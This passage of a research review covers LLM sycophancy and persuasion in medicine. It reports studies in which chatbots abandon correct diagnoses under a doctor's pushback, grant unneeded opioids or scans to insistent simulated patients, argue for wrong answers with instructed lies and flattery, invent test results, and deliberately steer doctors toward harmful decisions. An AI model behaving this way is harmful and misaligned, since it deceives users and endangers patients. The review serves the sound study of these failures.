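| Qwen3 80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 56% | 20% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% | 20% |
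| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 81% | 44% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 64% | 49% |

Lopez and colleagues call the models at the top conformist and those at the bottom dogmatic. When GPT-4o changes its answer to match a doctor's, the doctor should be almost exactly as unsure as before. The same change from GPT-5 with extended reasoning is much stronger evidence that the doctor is right. But this model rejects nearly three-quarters of right corrections, so the doctor learns little when it keeps its answer.

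A test that only measured resistance to wrong arguments would rank GPT-5 with extended reasoning far above the same model without it. Which of them ends up right more often depends on the doctor. If the doctor is right in 70% of disagreements, GPT-5 without reasoning finishes with the right diagnosis 77% of the time, and with extended reasoning only 47% of the time. If the doctor is right in 20% of them, the figures are 61% and 80%. The two versions break even when the doctor is right about 40% of the time. (This assumes that one side is always right, and that the doctor's wrong ideas are as plausible as the ones in the experiment.)

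In 20 of the 21 variants, a far-fetched diagnosis persuaded the model less often than a plausible one. Even so, when the doctor proposed a diagnosis that no expert would have considered, GPT-4o accepted it 78.5% of the time. Giving reasons had a less consistent effect. GPT-5, run without reasoning, abandoned a right diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the doctor gave reasons and in 16.5% when the doctor simply asserted the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way less often when the doctor gave reasons (42.9%) than when the doctor gave none (73.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that it may treat a bare assertion as an expert's verdict but examine an argument more critically.

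### Rank, numbers and a claimed guideline

Chatbots, like people, also defer to status and to majorities. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used 308 multiple-choice questions like those in medical licensing exams. They kept each case the same and varied who disagreed with the model. When its own answer would have differed, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a medical student's answer 3.5% of the time and a specialist's 14.4% of the time.

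Some deference to specialists is reasonable because they are more often right, but other reactions are harder to defend. When a medical student gave GPT-4o the right answer, the model was 3.2 points less accurate than when it was given no opinion. It also adopted wrong answers slightly more often from an American physician than from a Cameroonian one (10.9% compared with 8.4%).

A good track record is a better reason to defer, and the models responded strongly to it. Claude Sonnet 5 corrected 32.2% of its wrong answers when told that the physician had been right in six of the last nine cases, and 69.5% when told nine out of nine. With the perfect record, it also abandoned more of its right answers, 11.1% instead of 2.5%. Jacovi and colleagues count past performance as one of two sources of warranted trust, but the prompts contained only a claim about past performance, which anyone could type.

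Zhu and colleagues tested group pressure using only questions that the model had first answered correctly. GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in 1.4% of cases when one physician named a wrong answer, 22.0% when three physicians all named it, and 24.1% when a hospital review committee did. The rate rose to 29.6% when the committee disagreed without naming an alternative. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned its answer in 39.8% of cases when three physicians disagreed without naming an alternative, almost twice as often as with a committee.

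The researchers then added a sentence saying that the current clinical guideline supported the model's original answer. With that sentence added, every model gave way in at most 1.3% of cases, whoever was disagreeing. No model saw the guideline or checked that it existed, so the result doesn't show that evidence overcame pressure. Because every original answer was right, the experiment can't show whether the same sentence would make a model keep a wrong answer. It probably would, since the model would still have only the sentence to go on.

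Explanations had a larger effect than rank. When GPT-4o was wrong, a bare statement of the right answer corrected it 19.6% of the time, and adding a valid explanation raised this to 93.5%. When it was right, a bare statement of a wrong answer misled it 1.2% of the time, and adding an explanation that GPT-4o itself had fabricated on instruction raised this to 31.2%. The gap between how often it accepted right and wrong corrections grew from 18 points to 62, so explanations made the model better at telling them apart but also misled it much more often. In Lopez and colleagues' experiment, the same model had a gap of 3 points. The journal cases were probably harder than the exam questions, and their wrong diagnoses were probably harder to dismiss.

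Repetition can also pressure a chatbot into changing its answer. Zhu and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same message of disagreement ten times in a row, and it changed a right answer at least once in 22.7% of conversations, though it often changed back. When the message named a specific wrong answer, GPT-4o changed its answer in fewer conversations but ended more of them with a wrong answer, and final accuracy fell from 100% to 84.1%. Unlike the doctor's repeated estimate in Aumann's puzzle, the repeated message added no new evidence, because the researchers had fixed it in advance.

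### Patients who keep asking

Peng and colleagues tested a different kind of pressure, from patients who want treatment they don't need. A language model played a patient asking for opioids for a strained back, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or a CT scan for what was clearly a migraine. The chatbot under test played the doctor, with instructions to be empathetic and to follow the relevant guidelines. The patient would not accept a refusal and kept pressing for ten rounds, for example by expressing fear or citing supposed studies.

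Across 1,425 conversations, the 19 models agreed to the patient's request at rates ranging from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini) to 100% (Mistral Medium 3.1). Models agreed to CT scans most often (44.0%) and opioids least often (27.2%), perhaps because the dangers of opioids are more obvious. GPT-5 never agreed to opioids or antibiotics but agreed to 52% of requests for CT scans. The patient's tactics made little difference, with success rates between 35.1% and 39.3%.

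Peng and colleagues infer from this last result that resistance to sycophancy is a general property of a model. Lopez and colleagues' findings count against that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave in to a patient in one test, but in the other it abandoned a correct diagnosis in 73.9% of cases when a doctor merely asserted a wrong one. The tests differ in several ways, including whether the model had a guideline to follow, but evidently a model that resists pressure from patients may still defer to doctors.

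The patient in these conversations was always wrong, so a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score. The test therefore doesn't measure how a model would respond if the patient with the headache mentioned new weakness in one arm in the sixth round, which would be a good reason to order the scan.

### What developers say a chatbot should do

In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty, human agency and care.

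*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the spec's warning about two opposite mistakes. A model that aims for immediate approval fails people where they most need help, and a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. The model can therefore ask a user to think again before sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. It should also not slant an answer to match what it thinks the user wants to hear, although users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced an earlier version, which told models to avoid steering users with an agenda.

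Anthropic has a similar document, which it calls a constitution, for its model Claude. If a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. The constitution treats flattery and manipulation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. According to thezvi's summary in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the honesty it asks for includes being calibrated and non-manipulative. Calibration implies that Claude should change its mind if, and only if, the evidence changes.

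These aims can conflict. Suppose a chatbot puts the chance that a shadow is cancer at 60% and recommends a biopsy. The doctor, an experienced radiologist, replies that the shadow is harmless, which is evidence against cancer. If radiologists are four times as likely to call a shadow harmless when it is harmless as when it is cancer, the odds of cancer fall from 3:2 to 3:8, or a 27% chance. A calibrated chatbot would lower its estimate to 27% and explain that this is still high enough to justify a biopsy. If the doctor repeats the opinion more sharply, the estimate should stay at 27%.

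The chatbot could also ask what the radiologist's opinion is based on. An identical shadow on a scan from five years ago would be a good reason to lower the estimate again, though perhaps by less than usual, since the opinion may already reflect that scan. But suppose there is no old scan, and the doctor decides to send the patient home and asks the chatbot to draft a letter telling the patient that the scan was clear.

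Respect for the doctor's decision is a reason to write the letter, but the chatbot can't honestly call the scan clear. Minimising harm is a reason to argue further, and the most effective argument might be a vivid story about a patient who died after a similar decision. That story would be just as moving if this shadow were harmless, which is a good reason to consider it manipulative. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should respect a user's right to decide matters within their "own life and purview" and also give weight to other people's interests. The biopsy is within the doctor's purview, but it is the patient whose life is at risk.

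Both documents can reasonably be read as saying that the chatbot should state its disagreement and the reason for it, then offer a letter saying that the scan showed a small shadow which the doctor judged harmless. This leaves the decision with the doctor and gives the patient a chance to question it. It is less clear how many times the chatbot can object before it is pressuring the doctor. Published examples may not help much with such cases. thezvi argues that many of the new examples in the revised Model Spec have obvious answers, so the model learns little from them about hard cases.

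### Instructions or training?

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect its revised guidelines.

Peng and colleagues doubt that instructions alone can keep models from giving in, because every model in their study had the guidelines in its instructions and many still gave in. But they tried only one way of instructing the models, and two of the models never gave in. Lopez and colleagues compared different instructions and found that a single sentence could undo most of the damage from misleading notes. However, their models faced one set of notes rather than ten rounds of pressure.

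Both groups want changes in training as well. Lopez and colleagues think that chatbots are eager to agree partly because they are trained for consumers, and that hospitals will need a way to train models to form independent hypotheses. Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that training on even simple synthetic examples reduced sycophancy.

A model that agrees with doctors less often does not necessarily have better judgement. Extended reasoning made GPT-5 much better at resisting wrong corrections but also much worse at accepting right ones. Training that only rewarded a model for keeping its original answer could easily have the same result. To avoid this, developers would need pairs of examples in which the doctor is equally senior and equally insistent, but has good evidence in one and bad evidence in the other. A model could then do well only by assessing the evidence. Developers would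 also have to report both how often the model resists wrong corrections and how often it accepts right ones, since it could improve on either measure just by rejecting or accepting more corrections regardless of the evidence.

OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help its models learn the values in its document and understand the specific principles. Infobae reports that the company plans to share the results.

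## A conversational adviser that is always wrong

If a chatbot always backs down when challenged, or never does, challenging it won't help people judge whether its advice is right. Its track record might help more, but only if people notice it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving people an adviser that had been right every time, half the time or never, and measuring how often they still followed its advice.

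Their four experiments drew on 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question is whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. The researchers wanted questions that people would often get wrong and feel unsure about. In a trial run, 90 students got 47% of the questions right, and only 19% of the students answered correctly that the water in the pool falls.

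In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. A program then picked five questions for each student to discuss with an adviser. The first four were the two the student had answered correctly with the most confidence and the two answered wrongly with the most confidence. The fifth was one the student was very unsure about, and the program chose at random whether to take it from the student's right or wrong answers.

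The adviser was GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers assigned it an answer to each question and told it to argue for that answer as persuasively as it could, lying if that helped. Students knew only that they were chatting with "an advisor" who might not always be correct. After each chat, which lasted 1.2 minutes on average, they answered the question again and learned the right answer.

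On the first four questions, the adviser was either always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer, so it was right for about half of the students whatever its record. The main result is how often students then switched to its answer.

Some students would have switched on a difficult question even without an adviser. The researchers estimated how many from each student's initial confidence, *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

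**chance of switching = (1 − *c*) ÷ 2**

By this formula, a student who is certain never switches, and one who is purely guessing switches half the time. Average confidence on the fifth question was 21%, which gives a chance switching rate of about 40%. The formula is an assumption, since no group answered again without advice. It probably overestimates chance switching, because people who guess often repeat their guess when they see the same question again.

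### With and without the right answers

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 other students, who did not learn the right answers. These are the shares who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question:

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback (Experiment 1) | Without feedback (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
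| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

When students received feedback, the always-right adviser was significantly more persuasive than the always-wrong one. But the always-wrong adviser still changed 61% of answers, well above the estimated 40%, even though students had just seen it argue for four wrong answers in a row. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, and thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them.

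The content of the arguments did not help students either. On the fifth question in Experiment 1, they accepted 76% of right advice (R1) and 82% of wrong advice (R2), a difference that was not statistically significant. Their accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference to how much students relied on it. Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust, which changes an adviser's real quality, can also be applied to reliance. When students had feedback, reliance was 34 points higher with an always-right adviser than with an always-wrong one. When they didn't, it was 1 point higher. Students in Experiment 2 did rate the always-right adviser as making fewer errors, so some of them had noticed a difference, but they didn't act on it.

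The design kept students from judging the adviser by how often it disagreed with them, a clue that people often have outside the laboratory. The always-wrong adviser agreed with students on the two questions they had confidently got wrong and disagreed on the two they had confidently got right. The always-right adviser did the reverse. Each adviser therefore supported two of a student's firm beliefs and contradicted two others. A radiologist whose firm beliefs about scans are mostly right would hear more disagreement from a bad adviser than from a good one, and could use that to judge the adviser without ever learning the patient's diagnosis.

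Two-option questions also make poor advisers harder to recognise, because both answers are plausible. Yaniv and Kleinberger found in 2000 that people could recognise poor advisers without feedback when the task was to guess the year of a historical event, where an adviser who dated the US constitution to 1450 would be obviously unreliable.

### Talking people out of what they know

Students in the first two experiments were close to guessing on the fifth question, so they were easy to persuade. In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues made persuasion harder by choosing as the fifth question the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every student it persuaded switched from a right answer to a wrong one. According to the formula, students would switch by chance only about 3% of the time.

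The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to an adviser that was always right or always wrong, and to receive feedback or not. Half of the groups had a conversation with the adviser, as before. The others saw a bare hint, a single message that gave the adviser's answer without reasons.

| Record and feedback | Switched after a conversation | Switched after a bare hint |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
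| Always wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| Always right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

Overall, conversation persuaded 42% of students, and hints persuaded 17%. The adviser's record again affected persuasion only when students received feedback. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser was not statistically significantly more persuasive (48% compared with 38%).

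Trust can mislead people even when they have good reason for it. The students in the top row trusted the adviser because they had seen it get four answers out of four right, and that trust led 67% of them to abandon a correct answer they had been almost certain of. An adviser's record is useful only while the adviser keeps behaving as it did before, and this one had instructions to change.

There is only weak evidence that conversation builds a kind of trust that a hint cannot. A good record raised the odds of switching roughly eightfold in conversation and fivefold for hints, but the difference between these effects was not significant. It was barely significant on a secondary measure, change in confidence. Students may simply have learned how often the adviser's answer was right, as they might with a weather forecast, and the conversation may have had a separate persuasive effect.

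On the first four questions, the adviser won 81% of its disagreements with students who had conversations but no feedback when it was right, and 48% when it was wrong. But students who had resisted a series of its false arguments were no more sceptical of it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough of their answers to keep them, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

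### Human advisers

Experiment 4 compared an AI adviser, now GPT-5, with human ones. The participants were American adults recruited online, with an average age of 37. Some of them served as advisers, with the same assigned answers and instructions to persuade as the AI. Everyone who received advice also received feedback, and the adviser's record was either perfect or half right. The fifth question came from the same pool of confident answers as the first four, and the adviser was right about it half the time.

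On the first question, before it had any track record, GPT-5 persuaded people who disagreed with it 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. On the fifth question, it persuaded them 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% of the time after a mixed one. For human advisers, the record made no significant difference (51% and 45%).

A perfect record did not make either kind of adviser significantly more persuasive than it had been on the first question. That comparison was slightly unfair, because the advisers mostly argued for true answers on the first question. In an exploratory comparison that corrected for this, GPT-5's success at persuading rose from 74% to 90%. Still, reliance on the AI began high, so feedback had more room to lower it than to raise it.

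High initial trust could also explain why an always-wrong adviser kept so much influence in Experiment 1. If a student's earlier experience of AI amounts to nine right answers and one wrong, four more wrong answers bring the total to nine right out of 14, or 64%. It would still seem sensible to follow the adviser on a question the student knows nothing about. A student without that history should have stopped following it well before the fifth question.

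Human advisers were less persuasive, but people were better at telling their right arguments from their wrong ones. On the fifth question, people accepted 65% of right advice and 33% of wrong advice from human advisers. From GPT-5, they accepted 78% and 63%. (The gap was significant for human advisers and just short of significance for GPT-5, and the two gaps did not differ significantly from each other.)

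If an adviser is right in half of all disagreements, these rates imply a final accuracy of 66% for people with a human adviser and about 58% for people with GPT-5. Because GPT-5 is more persuasive, it would be the better adviser only if it was right in more than about 70% of disagreements, assuming the rates stayed the same.

Even when defending the true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". People who heard such explanations may have given the adviser little credit when the answer turned out to be right, which could be why a good record helped human advisers so little.

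### When a true answer has an advantage

The first two experiments found a truth advantage on the first question but not on the fifth. On the first question, before the adviser had any record, it won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, in the two experiments combined. The main difference between the two questions was the students' confidence, which averaged above 90% on the first four questions and just above 20% on the fifth.

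Jones and colleagues then pooled suitable conversations from all four experiments. They estimated that the AI's truth advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their answer and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident.

Nearly all of this difference came from people whose first answer was right. The AI talked 82% of them out of that answer when they were 50% confident in it, and 60% when they were 90% confident. People whose first answer was wrong gave way at similar rates however confident they were (83% and 77%).

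Prior knowledge is a plausible explanation. Someone who is right and sure of it often knows a fact or principle that contradicts the adviser's argument. Someone who is guessing has no such knowledge to check the argument against, so a fluent case for either answer will sound equally good. But confidence doesn't guarantee knowledge, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

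If this explanation is right, people are best protected from bad advice on subjects they already understand, where they need advice least. A doctor who knows why a shadow is harmless can find the flaw in an argument for a biopsy, but one who consults the software because the shadow is unfamiliar is in the same position as the students on the fifth question.

The advantage also seems to depend on conversation. Among students without feedback in Experiment 3, bare hints were no more persuasive on the first four questions when they were right (25%) than when they were wrong (32%). In a conversation, the adviser has to defend its answer, and some wrong answers are hard to defend. One question asked when a jar would be half full if the sourdough starter in it doubled in size every day and filled the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of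 conversations.

Across the experiments, the AI advisers conceded in 8% of conversations when arguing for a wrong answer, and in only one of 1,467 when arguing for a right one. When Jones and colleagues excluded these concessions, the pooled truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance, but its link with confidence remained. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that produced the most concessions. Models that follow instructions more strictly may defend wrong answers to the end, which would remove one way people find out that an answer is wrong.

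There are other reasons for caution. The pooled analyses were exploratory, and among students without feedback in Experiment 3, the advantage on the first question was small and not significant (65% compared with 59%). The true answer was also the one the model would have given if left to choose. Models may argue better for the answer they would have chosen anyway, in which case the advantage would disappear whenever that answer was wrong. Finally, each student talked to the adviser alone, with no opponent to help find flaws in its arguments.

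### Tactics, and who resisted them

Jones and colleagues used an LLM to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most consistently linked to success. When an AI adviser complimented the person's intelligence or reasoning, its odds of winning a disagreement were 55% higher. When the compliment came in its opening message, the odds were about two and a half times as high.

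Misleading statements were also associated with success, but the human coders who checked these labels often disagreed about what counted as misleading. Appealing to experts and acknowledging the other person's point were both associated with failure, but neither association held when the researchers analysed the tactics together. These results don't prove that flattery works, because an adviser may be more inclined to compliment someone who already seems to be starting to agree.

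Students who said they had more expertise in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but they were no harder to persuade. Of the traits the researchers measured, the best protection was a liking for effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. Its effect was modest, with a student one standard deviation lower on this trait about 4 percentage points more likely to be persuaded.

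### Would people do better with more at stake?

The students had little reason to care about the answers, and nobody paid them for being right. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did pay for correct answers in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Their participants took a ten-question quiz, again with two options per question, while chatting with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The persuader argued for the right answer on about half the questions and the wrong answer on the rest.

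Participants gave the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. Much of this gap is agreement that would have occurred without Claude, since people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with people who worked alone, participants were 12.2 points more accurate when Claude argued for the right answer and 15.1 points less accurate when it argued for the wrong one.

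Accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. If nobody moved away from the answer Claude recommended, Claude corrected about 41% of the people who would have been wrong and misled about 22% of those who would have been right. The gap of about 19 points is close to the 17 points that Jones and colleagues estimated for people who were 90% confident.

Claude's influence also declined during the quiz, but only when it argued for wrong answers. After participants had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader had no such effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount the model after seeing that it was unreliable. Students in Experiment 3 did not learn to do this without feedback. Payment may explain the difference, although the two experiments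 differed in many other ways.

Other features of the four experiments probably made the always-wrong adviser more dangerous than an ordinary chatbot that makes mistakes. Three of them used students with an average age of about 21, all at a single American university. The questions were ones where intuition tends to mislead. The models were explicitly allowed to lie, whereas a chatbot meant to be accurate might express doubt or revise its answer when challenged. The feedback was also all or nothing, while a doctor may get feedback late or for only some patients. It is unclear how much of this partial or delayed feedback would be enough.

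Five short chats are far fewer than many people have with a chatbot in a week. People who use a chatbot for longer might get better at spotting its mistakes, or they might become more attached to it.

### Preferring an adviser without following it

In all of these experiments, the adviser was trying to persuade. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied advisers who had not been told to do so. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before the final decision, some discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and a third group had no advice. The researchers told everyone with an adviser whether it would be an AI or a person, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed that they had chatted with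 a person.

People rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for human advisers, and found its advice more convincing. But average donations did not differ significantly between people given AI advice (£25.80), human advice (£28.30) and no advice (£30.40).

One reason may be that the two kinds of adviser recommended almost the same thing. Among those that suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for AI advisers and £35.90 for human advisers. When the researchers gave the model the decision directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversation it adapted to the person it was advising, and it approved of that person's plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers.

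An adviser that mostly endorses people's plans can earn high ratings without changing what they do. The AI that outperformed professional canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' test was instructed to raise money, which probably explains the difference better than how much people trusted it. Maier and colleagues' result is an average, so the advice could still have led some people to donate more and others less. There was also no correct donation, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's trust was deserved.

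### Warmth and personal detail

If flattery helps an adviser persuade people, a friendlier chatbot should be more persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested this in *Personalized to Persuade* by changing a chatbot's manner while keeping its arguments the same. Their 407 participants read about an imaginary city that planned to build automatic flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, then chatted with a chatbot built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

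The assistant had four versions. One was warm, with greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question". Another tailored its explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. A third did both, and a neutral version did neither.

The neutral assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each reduced this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the neutral one. Personal references may seem natural from a friendly assistant but odd from a formal one, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

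This counts against the idea that flattery caused the successes in the reasoning experiments, although a stock compliment with an emoji may work differently from praise for a person's actual reasoning.

None of these changes detectably affected the decision itself. In every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat. People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI rated the assistant's competence lower, yet were more likely to follow its advice. As with the donations, there was no correct answer. The experts and the assistant both gave opinions about an invented city, so the people who changed their minds may have been no worse off.

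The same three researchers ran a companion experiment, reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). They gave each of 199 people a warm or a neutral chatbot that answered six factual questions, three correctly and three wrongly. Participants could look up the answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

People who could check the chatbot's answers still relied on it too much. Whether they checked depended more on their existing attitudes to chatbots than on the particular answer, and some checked everything while others checked nothing. Consulting another AI source was associated with higher accuracy, but an ordinary web search was not.

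Here warmth did have an effect: it significantly increased agreement with the chatbot only when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers think people were less certain in those cases, so a friendly manner was enough to persuade them to accept the answer.

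## Doctors advised by chatbots, in trials and in clinics

In the reasoning experiments, people resisted false arguments best when they were already sure of the right answer, probably because they knew something that contradicted the argument. Medical knowledge should therefore help doctors resist false arguments about medicine. In Festor and colleagues' mock ward, intensive-care doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses, but those doses were extreme, and the system that recommended them could not respond to objections. A chatbot gives fluent medical reasons for its mistakes, and doctors are probably most likely to consult one about cases they find hard.

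### Seeing the chatbot's opinion first or second

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors, 39 of them in specialist training, up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Other doctors marked the answers without knowing whether a doctor or a chatbot had written them.

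The chatbot was GPT-4 with instructions for working alongside a doctor. One group of 27 doctors saw its opinion before forming their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources, such as Google or a medical reference site. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, read its opinion, and revised or kept their answers.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without the chatbot | 75% |
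| Doctors who saw its opinion second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw its opinion first | 85% |
| The chatbot alone | 87% |

Doctors did significantly better with the chatbot than without it, but the differences between the last three rows were not significant. The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's own first answers. Nobody revised their answers without the chatbot's help, so part of the seven-point rise may come from taking a second look.

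The chatbot also produced a table summarizing the two opinions, which listed each diagnosis, showed whether the doctor, the chatbot or both had proposed it, and gave a short critique. Everett and colleagues credit the gains to this collaborative design. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, ordinary GPT-4 had not significantly improved doctors' scores on the same cases, even though the model alone scored about as well as it did in the new trial. But 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Both groups in the new trial had access to the summary, so the trial cannot separate its effect from that of the chatbot's opinion. The chatbot also left out the summary in 10% of the second-opinion cases.

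The order did matter for the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most. Doctors who saw the chatbot's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these than doctors who saw it second. In the second-opinion group, the score for these parts rose in 52 cases after the doctor consulted the chatbot and fell in 12. The trial did not measure R1 and R2. Since the chatbot's answers were usually good, doctors could have gained simply by following it more often.

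The second opinion may have been weaker because it was less independent. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the chatbot's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the chatbot had read them first, and in 3% when it had not. The chatbot sometimes followed the doctor even when instructed to disregard the doctor's answers, the same weakness that Lopez and colleagues measured. A hospital could avoid influence in both directions by having the doctor and the chatbot answer separately before showing each the other's answer.

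Few of the doctors' changes seem to have depended on a long discussion. Fourteen of the 43 doctors in the second-opinion group typed nothing beyond the case and their answers, yet all 14 changed something after reading the chatbot's reply. One doctor in the other group challenged the chatbot for writing that a patient had a fever when the case didn't mention one, and the chatbot replied that it had made a mistake. The error was easy to catch because the case gave the patient's temperature as 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), which is below the usual threshold for a fever.

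Nearly all the doctors (96–97%) agreed that seeing the chatbot's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. Because almost everyone became more confident, doctors couldn't use that added confidence to recognise the 12 cases in which the chatbot made the answer worse.

### Deliberate errors and trained doctors

Unlike Everett and colleagues, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues deliberately put errors in some of the chatbot's advice in their study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its answers. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) about them. Half had access to sound advice throughout, while the other half had access to advice with serious errors in three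 cases.

*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The chatbot instead suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. It cited as evidence a test of her muscles' electrical activity, but the case included no such test.

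Doctors with access to flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those with sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This gap probably understates the effect of reading a flawed answer, because only three of the six answers were flawed and consulting the chatbot was voluntary. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

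The invented muscle test is harder to excuse than most errors, because the doctors had the whole case in front of them and could have looked for the test there. Some presumably did, and the course may have helped them, but the trial included no doctors who hadn't taken it to compare them with.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source has this effect. Their objection to the term "automation bias" is fair, because a mistaken note from a colleague might have lowered the scores just as much, and the trial did not include one. To show that doctors are especially vulnerable to machines, researchers would have to give two groups the same wrong suggestion and tell only one group that it came from a chatbot. The trial does show overreliance, since doctors who could have reached the right answer from the case did worse when the advice was wrong.

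If the objection is right, a course about chatbots won't do much for doctors, who are misled by plausible errors in general, and it may be better to tell them how reliable each piece of advice is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) attached cues about accuracy to the advice, and scores rose by 7.6 points. This fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people judge answers better when the wording matches the model's uncertainty. The errors are still just as worrying, because a model that consistently gets something wrong can mislead every doctor who uses it, not just the few who would ask a mistaken colleague.

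Qazi and colleagues' first trial had no group without AI, but an older American study measured clinicians' unaided accuracy. As Bihorac recounts, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) had 457 clinicians assess patients with acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model, their accuracy fell 11.3 points below their unaided baseline. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

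### A chatbot that steers doctors towards harm

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that had a goal, whereas the flawed advice in the previous studies served none. The participants were 225 doctors from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injury or disease. They made a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment in anonymised cases with a chatbot's help.

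Each doctor used the same model under two sets of instructions, without knowing it. The chatbot steered the doctor towards correct options under one set and harmful options under the other. A panel of experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

| | Chatbot steering towards correct options | Chatbot steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
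| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Doctors who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

The remaining decisions were neither correct nor among the harmful targets. The rates cover 2,485 decisions, or about 11 per doctor.

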